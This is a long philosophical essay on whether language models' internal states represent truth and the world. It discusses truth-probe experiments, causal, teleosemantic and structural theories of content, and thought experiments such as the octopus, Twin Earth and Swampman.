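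When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the consistency method on plain sentences and their negations, accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. They doubt that stricter consistency requirements would be enough, because properties other than truth can also meet them. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is not both, is always 1, and this holds if "commonly believed" is replaced with any other property. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to have many features that represent what various groups of people believe, because these help predict internet text, and such beliefs will often be about as consistent as the model's own.

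Later probes work much better on negated statements. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes did better than chance on none of six topics with Llama-2-7B, but on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures were due more to the models than to the probes. *Social Priors* (2026) also reports a direction in Qwen3-32B that perfectly separates true from false among both plain and negated statements. However, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that superficial changes in how a statement is presented still make the separation between true and false worse, even for models that usually answer correctly on standard tests.

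### What better data can settle

Suppose we find the hiker's map, and both a well and an old oak stand at the spot marked with a cross. We can't tell from the cross's position which one she meant, but she may have meant the well, and she might have recorded that in her diary. If the cross is instead just two scratches from the inside of her rucksack, nothing makes it stand for the well rather than the oak, and further surveying won't change that.

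The first case is an example of evidential underdetermination, where a state has a definite content but we can't tell from our evidence what it is. The second is an example of constitutive underdetermination. For tracking, this means that even all the facts about what a state tracks, for every possible input, would not make its content one thing rather than another.

Better datasets help with the evidential kind. Marks and Tegmark tested whether their probes tracked truth or just probable text. In their plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the statement. In the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation was negative,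 while the truth probes generalised well in the larger models. So probability alone cannot explain what the truth probes detected.

A more recent dataset separates truth from acceptance. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical characters such as Darwin. For each of 15 characters, they collected false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Since all the statements are false, a difference in score between the two groups can't be due to a difference in truth.

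When Llama 3.3 70B played a character, through either a prompt or extra training, the probe's scores shifted in favour of the falsehoods that the character would have believed, and this held for all 15 characters. On a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1, these falsehoods averaged 0.43 after the extra training. The training had raised them by only 0.05, so they were already well above the average falsehood. The probe was evidently sensitive to something besides present-day truth, though Sturgeon and colleagues accept that this could be coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text. Researchers could try to separate these possibilities with another dataset.

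Researchers can't use labelled data to separate "true" from "true and verifiable", because they would need true statements that nobody can verify, and nobody can label those. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the number of stars in the Milky Way. It is either even or odd, so one of those two statements is true, but nobody can tell which one to label true in a test set. This is still a problem of evidence, because the two properties differ and the state might represent one and not the other.

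Suppose we could overcome even this limit and had correct labels for every possible statement in every possible circumstance. We could then tell "true" from "widely believed" and from "verifiable", because there are possible cases in which they differ. But some properties coincide in every possible case. A flat figure with straight sides has three sides if and only if it has three angles, so no collection of figures, however large, could show whether a state tracks the sides or the angles. Yet a child can believe that a figure has three sides without having thought about its angles, so believing that it has three sides seems to be different from believing that it has three angles. Similarly, a statement that is clearly true or false is true if and only if its negation is false, so no dataset can separate these two properties either.

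Little seems to be lost by treating a statement's being true and its negation's being false as a single content described in two ways. This is much less plausible for a fact about the world and membership in the set of token sequences that produce a given state. Believing that Toronto is in Canada is very different from believing that a string of tokens belongs to a certain enormous set. Yet the state tracks membership in that set perfectly, because the set is defined as exactly the inputs that produce the state.

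More data would even favour the set over truth, because whenever the state occurs with a false statement, that statement belongs to the set but isn't true. To keep truth as the content, we have to count such cases as mistakes, and the facts about tracking give us no reason to do so. Fodor's own suggestion for a reason was that cows produce H only because horses do, and not the other way round. Teleosemantic theories appeal instead to what evolution or learning selected H to do.

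## Fixing content by causes and training history

The cross on the hiker's map stands for a well because she decided it would. Nobody made such a decision about H, the state the farmer's brain enters when she sees a horse, and sometimes when she sees a distant cow at night. Philosophers who favour environmental grounding think H's causes or history can determine what it stands for instead. They have to explain why H is about horses, and not about "horses or distant cows at night", without relying on H's meaning, which is what they want to explain.

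### Causal theories

Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977 that a state represents that p if, under optimal conditions, it is causally correlated with p. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, he defined optimal conditions biologically, as those in which the mechanisms that produce the state work well. Choosing daylight as the optimal condition would presuppose that the farmer's state H is about horses. The biological definition handles the case in which the farmer mistakes a cow for a horse while feverish. It is less clear that it handles the same mistake made at night, because her eyes may be doing exactly what healthy human eyes do in the dark.

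A language model has no biology, so the nearest thing it has to a healthy mechanism is a network running with the weights that training gave it. Such a network could still respond to "Bats are blind" as it does to true statements, if enough people write that bats are blind. We could add that the training texts must be accurate, but then we would be choosing the conditions to get the content we wanted.

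Dretske answers that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of its learning period. The state can still be false later, because circumstances may change after learning. If the farmer learned to recognise horses in daylight, H came to mean "horse", and a cow at night can now produce it falsely. One objection is that a cow at night would also have produced H during her lessons if anyone had shown her one. She may never have seen a grey horse in those lessons either, and it is hard to say why what she learned should cover the grey horse but not the cow.

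This theory is in one way easier to apply to models than to people, because training has a definite end. But Dretske requires a probability of 1, so if the state accompanied even a few false sentences at the end of training, that would normally rule out truth as its content. Strictly applied, the theory gives the state either a content about tokens or no content.

Fodor's theory explains error by what he calls asymmetric dependence, without appealing to good conditions or a learning period. Zebras make people think of zebras, and so do mules painted to look like them. If zebras stopped causing that thought, painted mules would stop too, because they cause it only by looking like zebras. But if people learned to spot the paint, zebras would still cause it. Because the mules' effect depends on the zebras' effect and not the reverse, the thought is about zebras, and it is a mistake when a painted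 mule causes it. The farmer's cow example counts as a mistake for the same reason.

We can apply the same test to the model. Suppose people had always written that Toronto was in the United States, even though it was in Canada. A model trained on those texts would presumably treat "Toronto is in Canada" as false. Now suppose Toronto really was in the United States, but people wrote exactly what they write today. The model would still treat "Toronto is in Canada" as true. So the fact affects the model only through the texts, and the texts would have the same effect whatever the facts were. By Fodor's test, the model's state seems to be about what people write.

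However, someone in Australia who has only read about Toronto is in much the same position as the model, and her belief is about the city. Fodor's theory therefore needs a way to count the city, rather than the intermediate causes, as what the belief is about. It might help that no particular text is necessary. If one encyclopedia left Toronto out, another would do, just as the farmer can recognise a horse from many different patterns of light. But the farmer still needs some pattern of light and the model still needs some text, so the problem returns if "some text or other" counts as a single cause.

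### Millikan and Neander on the toad

A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is its function. Teleosemantic theories apply the same reasoning to representations. A state can represent something no matter how often it occurs in error, as long as its correct occurrences explain why the mechanism behind it exists. A rabbit's alarm can represent a predator even if the wind sets it off nine times out of ten. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make this point about prey animals in general, for which a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator.

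Teleosemanticists disagree about which part of a state's history determines what it represents. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured it because toads with it caught more flies. According to the philosopher Karen Neander, a perceptual state represents what it was selected to respond to, so the toad's state represents something small, dark and moving. Ruth Millikan looks at the state's consumer, which is the mechanism that uses it. The toad's tongue and stomach use this state and benefit from it only when there is food in front of the toad, so on her theory it represents food. If a toad snaps at a small dark pellet that an experimenter rolls past, it has made no perceptual mistake on Neander's theory but has misrepresented the pellet on Millikan's.

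The two theories also seem to disagree about the magnetic bacterium that swims the wrong way in southern seas. It is in error on Millikan's theory, because it needs safe water, but on Neander's its magnets may be indicating the local field correctly.

Both theories handle the farmer's cow well. She kept the habit of entering H because it helped her feed, saddle and avoid horses, and distant cows contributed nothing to that. In a language model, the consumer of a state is the rest of the network, and what it needs depends on what training rewarded. Working out what training rewarded is the hardest question for this approach, but some critics think the question doesn't even arise for a model trained on text, because it has no connection with anything outside text.

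### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this objection with a thought experiment in 2020. Two English speakers live on neighbouring desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting what each of them will send. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but Bender and Koller thought it would fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has no idea what coconuts are.

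This has not held up as a prediction about language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that current models often give plausible answers to questions of that kind, so they consider an octopus whose replies are always good enough that the islanders never notice the change. Many people would still say that its messages mean nothing in themselves and that the islanders supply all the meaning.

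In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, in which every word leads only to more words. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a counterpart for neural networks, the vector grounding problem. It is the problem of how lists of numbers can refer to things in the world, without depending on people to interpret them, if the network handles them only by arithmetic.

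Harnad's own solution was to connect words with sensory images. But an image of a dog also has to be about dogs, so the same question arises for the image. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the same reply to three other proposals, which connect a word with other words, with what a conversation partner understands by it, or with entries in a database. They conclude that the problem concerns only what they call referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

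### Reaching the world through text

The octopus has an indirect link to coconuts, because the islanders write about them after seeing them. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that cats similarly cause people to write about cats, and those texts shape a model's activations. This causal chain is long, but people rely on long ones too. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium. Most people have never been near it and learned about it from others, many of whom had also only heard or read about it, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. But people do have direct contact with many other things, and a model trained only on text has none.

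Text also reflects the world in ways that don't depend on what any single word refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention "Veni, vidi, vici", where the verbs come in the order of the events. Across billions of sentences, such regularities contain a lot of information about the order in which things happen and which things go together.

A representation also doesn't have to be an effect of the thing it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein borrow Stampe's example of a barometer. A fall in air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm, so the reading can represent the storm without the storm having caused it. Similarly, the solar eclipse of November 2030 has not caused any of the text in a model's training data, but the Moon's orbit is a cause of both the eclipse and the astronomers' tables that the data may include.

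Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as physicists did about atoms. They cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to match the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to each hidden state, although the networks received only the process's output. The octopus carries information about the catapult, but Goldstein and Levinstein are still unsure whether it has internal states about the catapult that guide its predictions, or whether anything has selected it to track catapults.

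Another reply is that the octopus could refer to coconuts the way most people refer to Aristotle, by using a word that others already use for the same thing. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) discusses a version of this reply by Mandelkern and Linzen. A student who has never heard of the mathematician Peano reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so her claim is false. It is still about Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model gets its words from the same community, and that those words keep their history of use.

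Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing requires an intention. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined hearing the name "Napoleon" and deciding to give it to his pet aardvark. He would not be referring to the emperor, because a person who takes over a name must intend to use it for the same thing as before. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very slight, perhaps no more than an intention to take part in the language. They admit they see no clear argument either way about whether models can have it.

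Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, try to do without the intention. They imagine a bank whose AI system, SmartCredit, rejects a mortgage application because it has given the applicant a score of 550. She asks why that number is an assessment of her creditworthiness. The details of the calculation don't answer her question, since the same network with other training data could have ended up rating people's political affiliation. They look for the answer in the system's causal history, but think existing causal theories of content are too closely tailored to human beings and need adapting. For names, they propose that a system can denote whatever was the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training.

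Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has only one vector for the name. Either that vector has no dominant source, or its dominant source is a famous boxer, in which case the model refers to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. But a model has a single vector for a name only at the input. Attention then mixes in information from the earlier words, so "Muhammad" after a boxing report and "Muhammad" after a loan application produce different activations, and each could have its own dominant source. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other objection, that most effects don't represent their causes, is harder to answer.

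*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that a model's reference depends on training as well as on the history of words. On this account, if models refer at all, they do so because people's use of words to refer to things has left traces in language, and because training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations.

### What training selects for

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post that shares its title with their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions a state must meet to be about something in the world. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying this information helped the system. Text can satisfy the first condition, so the dispute is mainly about the second.

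Training resembles natural selection in some ways. Weights that reduce prediction errors tend to stay, as do traits that help an animal reproduce. Mutations are random, whereas the training algorithm adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, because what counts as success is clear in both processes.

The difficulty is that success in the first phase of training means predicting the next token, and a prediction can succeed whether or not the text is true. Suppose that 60% of the texts containing "Bats are" continue with "blind", and 40% with "not blind". A model that gives "blind" the probability q has an average error, in bits, of

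−0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂ (1 − q).

The error is lowest, at 0.97 bits, when q, the probability the model gives to "blind", is 0.6. A model that followed the facts and gave "blind" only 0.1 would have an error of 2.05 bits, and training would push it back towards 0.6. So this phase of training rewards tracking common opinion when it differs from the truth. When the two agree, as they do about Toronto, a state that tracks either one will help, so we can't tell from the fact that training kept the state which one it was selected to track.

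Tracking the facts can still help a model predict text, as it did for Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, which separated true statements from false ones. This is clearest where facts alone determine the text. Researchers have trained a model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Legal moves depend on where the pieces are, so an internal state that tracks the position helps predict the next move, and popular mistakes about the position don't affect the lists. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively accept that training on prediction alone can ground states in such restricted domains. But Goldstein and Levinstein remark that the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar that allows some sequences and forbids others. Finding that a model represents the Othello board is therefore weak evidence about what a model trained on ordinary text represents.

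Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the second phase of training, in which developers tune the model towards answers that people prefer. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. A common method, direct preference optimisation, then adjusts the weights to reduce

−log σ( β [ log (P(a) / P₀(a)) − log (P(b) / P₀(b)) ] ).

Here a is the answer the judges preferred and b is the one they rejected. P is the probability that the model now gives an answer, P₀ is the probability it gave before tuning, β is a constant, and σ is the function used earlier to turn a probe's score into a probability. The quantity falls as a becomes more likely relative to b. Tuning keeps and strengthens states that carry information about the facts because they make true answers more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that producing true statements has become one of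 the model's functions. On this view, a false statement is a failure to perform that function, regardless of how users interpret the statement.

But the formula contains only the judges' choices, not the facts themselves. If the judges believe that bats are blind, tuning will reward the model for agreeing with them. A defender can reply that competent judges usually prefer an answer because it is true, and that natural selection also works through intermediate steps, such as the toad's digestion. I think the comparison favours the critic, because toads that ate only pellets would starve, whereas a model that shared all its judges' errors would still receive the highest reward.

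The argument is stronger when the reward depends on the fact and not on anyone's opinion of it. Developers also train models on tasks that software can check, for example by running a program the model has written. A mistaken belief among programmers won't make a broken program pass its tests, so if a state survives this training because it tracks whether code works, there is good reason to think it is about whether code works. Developers don't usually check claims like "Toronto is in Canada" this way.

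Even a state that meets both conditions may not be a belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare such states to the neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges, which represent edges without knowing anything about them. In a comment on their post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune ordinary feedback controllers until the controllers' internal states guide successful behaviour. If those states have content too, then content is common and belief requires much more.

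### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs of language models mean nothing. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false, although her words would be true on the reading her listeners find natural. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that her intention settles what "bat" means here. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else, and a speaker has to be following one set of conventions rather than another. They argue that a model has no such intentions, so nothing settles what its words mean. People read a meaning into them, as they might if an ant traced the same sentence in the sand.

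A speaker can have the intentions they have in mind without being able to put them into words. Her internal states only have to correspond to things in the world and explain what she says. Whether a model has such states depends on its activations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say models don't have them, partly because "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. But as with "Muhammad", that is true only of the input vector.

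Their other main reason is that models learn to predict tokens from start to finish, so any implicit beliefs they had would be about tokens. This step again depends on what training selects for, and someone who accepts Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer to that question will reject the step. The disagreement about outputs therefore rests on the disagreement about internal states.

### Twin Earth

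In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that "water" nevertheless meant H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, even for two speakers who were alike in every relevant internal respect.

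Suppose that someone on each planet trains a language model on everything written there before 1750. The texts match letter for letter, and the two models start with the same weights and are trained on the texts in the same order, so they end up with identical weights. Given the sentence "There is water in this glass", they have identical activations, and any probe gives the same output for both. But the writers on Earth had encountered H₂O, while those on Twin Earth had encountered XYZ. If causes or history fix content, the Earth model's state is about H₂O and the Twin Earth model's is about XYZ. If the glass contains XYZ, the same activations would be false in the Earth model and true in the Twin Earth model.

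Examining a model's activations therefore could not by itself reveal the whole content of its states. Researchers would also need to know where the training texts came from. This is seldom a problem in practice, because they already know the texts came from Earth.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a more extreme case against the idea that models inherit meaning from their training texts. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models respond only to statistics that correlate with meaning. Someone who accepts Putnam's conclusion can agree that the weights would be the same and still hold that the words differ in meaning, as "water"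 does on the two planets. But this difference in meaning would explain nothing about how the models behave, which is one reason some philosophers also recognise a narrow content that such twins share.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment tests theories that rely on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. The copy behaves like the original, but it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content depends on selection or learning, none of the copy's states is about anything.

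The equivalent for a language model is a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights, typically stored in 16 bits each, so tossing a coin for each bit would produce them about once in 2 to the power of 128 billion attempts. The random network would output that Toronto is in Canada, and a truth probe would score the same on both networks. But the random network's states represent nothing under Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, because Toronto had no part in producing the network and no training selected any of its states.

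Many people find this hard to accept, because the two networks would be equally useful to anyone who asked them a question. A defender can reply that other things depend on history too, since a forged banknote may be physically identical to a real one and still not be money. Landau and Keren describe a milder version of the view from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. He accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they could acquire it as Swampman interacted with his surroundings and learned from success and failure. The lucky network could acquire content in the same way if someone trained it further. If its weights stayed fixed, as a model's usually do while people use it, it might never acquire any, however many questions it answered correctly.

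An ordinary copy of a trained model, by contrast, can inherit the original's functions, because its weights result from the training that produced the original. A young toad's eyes similarly inherit their functions from its parents' eyes.

### Images, robots and tools

Many current models accept images as well as text, which shortens the causal chain from Toronto. But Coelho Mollo and Millière think image input is neither necessary nor enough to fix what a model's states are about. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its data would be far richer than text, but it would still be predicting recordings. They reach a similar conclusion about CLIP, a real model trained on images and text, because nothing in its training gave its states the function of tracking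 the world.

A robot body doesn't automatically help either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps a robot can carry out, but the model's weights don't change when the robot succeeds or fails, so its states keep the meanings they already had. Models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, by contrast, are trained partly to turn images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series as examples. Some of the states in these models survive training because they help the robot act successfully, and whether a robot succeeds in picking up a cup depends on where the cup is, not on what people have written about it.

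Tools can also give a model a new causal link to a fact. A model trained last year can't by itself detect that a border moved last night. With a search engine, it could find this morning's news, and its activations would then depend on where the border is now. Whether any of its states has the function of using this link still depends on training, particularly on whether the model was rewarded for getting the facts right with the help of what it found.

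It is also less obvious which part of such a system has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière list several candidates, including the language model, a planning module, and the whole system of model, memory and tools running over time. Different parts might acquire content through different histories. They also take seriously the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept, because the pressures that shaped them were so different from those that shaped human minds. In that case, "Toronto is in Canada" might be only the closest English translation of what a model represents.

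## Fixing content by internal configuration

If causes or training history fix content, two identical networks can differ in what their states represent. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives a more realistic example than a network made by tossing coins. Suppose a developer tunes a language model on people's feedback, but the model already answers so well that the tuning changes none of its weights. If only tuning on feedback connects a model's states with the world, the tuned model can refer to Toronto and the untuned one can't, although their weights are identical. If people then copy both models, and copy the copies, whether a copy refers to anything depends on which original it came from.

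Søgaard considers this absurd. Someone who accepts that a perfect forgery isn't money could accept this too, but anyone who agrees with him has a reason to look for content in how a system's states are arranged and connected. That description covers three different ideas.

Structural correspondence is the idea that states represent things because relations among the states mirror relations among the things. On the hiker's map, the distances between the marks mirror the distances between the places. More exactly, a correspondence f assigns a thing to each state so that, for any two states a and b,

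a R b if and only if f(a) S f(b),

where R is a relation between states and S a relation between things. R and S need not be the same kind of relation. Rats have brain cells called place cells, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in one particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations have strong connections with each other, so a pattern of connections mirrors a pattern of distances.

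According to the conceptual role view, a state's content comes from its inferential connections with other states. For example, although there is no object for "and" to resemble, a symbol means "and" if the system infers p and infers q from "p and q", and infers "p and q" from p and q together.

Narrow content is content that depends on a system's internal states alone, so two internally identical systems must share it. It is whatever the models on Earth and Twin Earth have in common when they process "There is water in this glass". The definition leaves open how internal states fix this content. They might do so through their structure or their conceptual roles, but neither has to be purely internal. A structural correspondence relates internal states to things in the world, and a conceptual role can include how perception leads to a thought and how a thought leads to action.

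### Colours, directions and maps in text-only models

Evidence for structural correspondence comes from models trained only on text. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how three such models represent colour words with how people see colours. They located 18 common English colour terms in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They also put each term into hundreds of simple sentences like "the skirt is red" and averaged each model's activations across them. If the models' structure mirrors that of colour, terms with similar activations should name colours that look alike.

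Abdou and colleagues measured whether colours that look more alike also have more similar activations in a model. For example, violet looks more like purple than like olive, so they checked whether its activations are also closer to those for purple. Their measure is 1 if the two orderings always agree and 0 if they agree half of the time. The best layer of BERT scored 0.24, or agreement in about 62% of comparisons, and the best layer of another model, ELECTRA, scored 0.23. When they shuffled the colours, they found no significant correspondence.

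Much simpler methods did nearly as well. Counting which words appear within three words of each colour term scored 0.17, and fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23. The larger models had a slightly greater advantage in a second test, which fitted a linear map from activations to the colour space. BERT and ELECTRA scored 0.76 and 0.78, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the simpler methods. So a good part of the structure of colour can be found in which words people use together.

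Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could extend such a structure to new cases. They gave GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with the direction of the 1. The examples covered only one part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast. The model then had to name directions from another part, such as south and west. Its top answer was right 30% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing among the eight directions, and the right answer was among its top three 60% of the time. Smaller models did little or no better than guessing.

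GPT-3 might have memorised labelled grids from the internet. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated all the directions by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so that "north" might go with a 1 on the right-hand side. A person told that east is north will conclude that west is south, and GPT-3 made the same kind of adjustment. Its accuracy was 29% in the rotated worlds, but fell to 8% when the labels were random and so had no structure to extend. A similar test with the names and numerical codes of 367 colours gave 23% in the true world, 21% in rotated worlds and 11% with random labels. Goldstein and Levinstein cite both studies as evidence that language models satisfy structural theories of representation.

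The largest structures involve geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activation over the last token of each name. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not been trained on. The figure was 86% for places in the United States but only 36% for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. Similar probes accounted for 84% of the variation in historical figures' years of death and 75% of the variation in the publication dates of news headlines.

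Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the map might be in the probe and not in the model. If the model represented only which country each place is in, a probe could still learn each country's coordinates from its training labels and put every place at the centre of its country. The predictions would look like a world map even though the model represented no geometry. To test for this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe, then used it to locate places in that country. When a place's country was in the training data, about 7% of other places' predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. This rose to 16% for places in the left-out countries, where random guessing would give 50%.

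The probe tended to put the countries left out of its training data in the right direction but not at the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model has a geometry of its own, and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. But the model might instead represent membership in a hierarchy of overlapping regions that don't follow national borders.

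### Newman's problem and the compass

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Any collection with the right number of members has any given structure, provided we are free to choose the relation between its members. Suppose a brain has four states, with strong connections between some of them. We can assign any four teacups to the states, one to each, and call two cups "linked" if their states are strongly connected. The cups then have the same structure as the states. If this correspondence were enough for representation, the states would represent the cups and every other set of four things in the universe.

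An obvious response is to allow only relations that exist independently of the states, such as distance or similarity, and not ones invented for the purpose. This rules out most teacups, but it doesn't narrow the possible contents to one.

Suppose that a system has four states, A, B, C and D. A is similar to B and D but very different from C, and B is similar to A and C but very different from D. This mirrors the four main compass points, if similar states go with adjacent points and very different states with opposite ones. But which state is north? We can assign any of the four points to A. The opposite point then has to go to C, and the remaining two can go to B and D either way round. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 assignments, all of which fit the structure perfectly:

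| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | east | south | west |
| east | south | west | north |
| south | west | north | east |
| west | north | east | south |
| north | west | south | east |
| west | south | east | north |
| south | east | north | west |
| east | north | west | south |

The first four rows turn the compass and the last four also flip it over. The structure rules out the other 16 ways of assigning four points to four states, but it doesn't determine which of these eight is right. It also doesn't show that the states are about directions. Spring is next to summer and winter and opposite autumn, so the four seasons fit just as well.

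Patel and Pavlick's turned worlds are a real example of this. GPT-3 did equally well in the true and the turned worlds, which is good evidence that it was using relations between directions and not memorised answers. But because those relations fit both kinds of world equally well, they can't be what makes "north" mean north rather than east.

### Richer structures

Real systems have far more than four states, and a richer structure usually has fewer symmetries. If the system also has a relation that mirrors "next clockwise", this rules out the flipped compasses and leaves four assignments. If it also has a state for the place where the sun rises, connected only with the state for east, just one assignment is left.

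Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested how far a network's internal configuration can fix what its neurons represent. He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten output neurons, one for each digit, and he shuffled them so that their order no longer showed which was which. He then tried to work out which digit each neuron stood for from the network's connections alone.

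For each pair of output neurons, he calculated how similar their incoming weights were. In a network that has learned digits, the neurons for two digits that look alike might have similar weights. He averaged these similarities over five networks in which he knew which digit each neuron represented, and used the averages as a reference. For each of ten other networks, he tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the neurons and kept the one whose similarities were closest to the reference.

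This identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training. In networks trained without dropout, accuracy was 38%, compared with 10% for guessing. The correct ordering often fitted only slightly better than many wrong ones. Lässig also trained a decoder network on the similarities from 800 labelled networks, and it reached 75% accuracy with dropout and 25% without.

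He then repeated the matching with fewer neurons. With two, accuracy was exactly at chance, because each neuron is as similar to the other as the other is to it, so their similarity can't be used to tell them apart. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as he added neurons, up to the perfect score with ten. We would expect this if richer structures have fewer symmetries.

The networks trained without dropout are a problem for the idea that this similarity structure fixes content, because they recognised digits about as well as the others. If a neuron stood for 3 only because of its place in the structure, it would be much less definite which digit each neuron in these networks stood for, yet nothing in their performance suggests this. We could also find out within seconds what each neuron responds to by showing the network some digits, but that would use the network's relations to images,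 which a purely internal account was supposed to avoid.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, mention a larger example of matching by structure, in which researchers aligned the word vectors of two languages and translated between them fairly well without being told what any word meant. The relations among thousands of words evidently have few symmetries. Søgaard considers this strong evidence that such models learn more than relations between words, but both sets of vectors come from texts by people who live in the same world and talk about many of the same things. The method finds the best match between two structures that we already know belong together. It can't exclude a third structure that has the same shape but a different subject, as the seasons do in the compass case.

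Søgaard responds directly to Newman by arguing that we aren't free to choose the relation between a model's states, because the standard measure of similarity between vectors is fixed in advance. He also requires the relations in a world model to be ones that people can recognise, such as distance or "is a kind of", and adds that the correspondences in real models are only approximate. Requiring recognisable relations does exclude invented relations between teacups. But fixing how we measure similarity inside the model doesn't settle which relation in the world that similarity corresponds to. Allowing approximate matches should also let in more candidates, since they are easier to find than exact ones.

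### What a decoder contributes

Lässig's perfect score depended on five networks whose neurons he had already labelled. Someone could object that the content comes from the decoder and not from the networks. He replies that the structure his decoders find is already in the networks, whereas the rules for reading a file as a picture or a song are conventions. The decoders also work on networks with different numbers of hidden neurons.

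He is right that the regularity belongs to the networks, since no choice of labels could make ten unrelated networks agree with the reference. But suppose that in another country people write 7 for three and 3 for seven, and the handwritten shapes are otherwise the same and just as common. Networks trained there to sort the shapes would have the same structures as Lässig's. A researcher there, using five local networks as a reference, would report "seven" wherever Lässig reports "three", and both would be right every time about the networks in their own country. Since the structure is the same in both countries, it can't be what makes one neuron mean three and the other seven.

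This leaves open whether the structure fixes content about shapes, which are the same in both countries. A state could have content even if we need labels to find out what it represents, just as Chinese has meaning even if we need a dictionary to understand it. But the decoder's success doesn't show that the structure gives the neurons their content. The training images cause each neuron to respond to a certain shape, and they also cause the similarities between the neurons, so a decoder would work just as well if the images fixed the content and the similarities merely accompanied it. Its accuracy shows that a neuron's place in the structure tracks which shape the neuron responds to. Inferring content from that tracking is the same step as inferring a representation of truth from a truth probe's accuracy.

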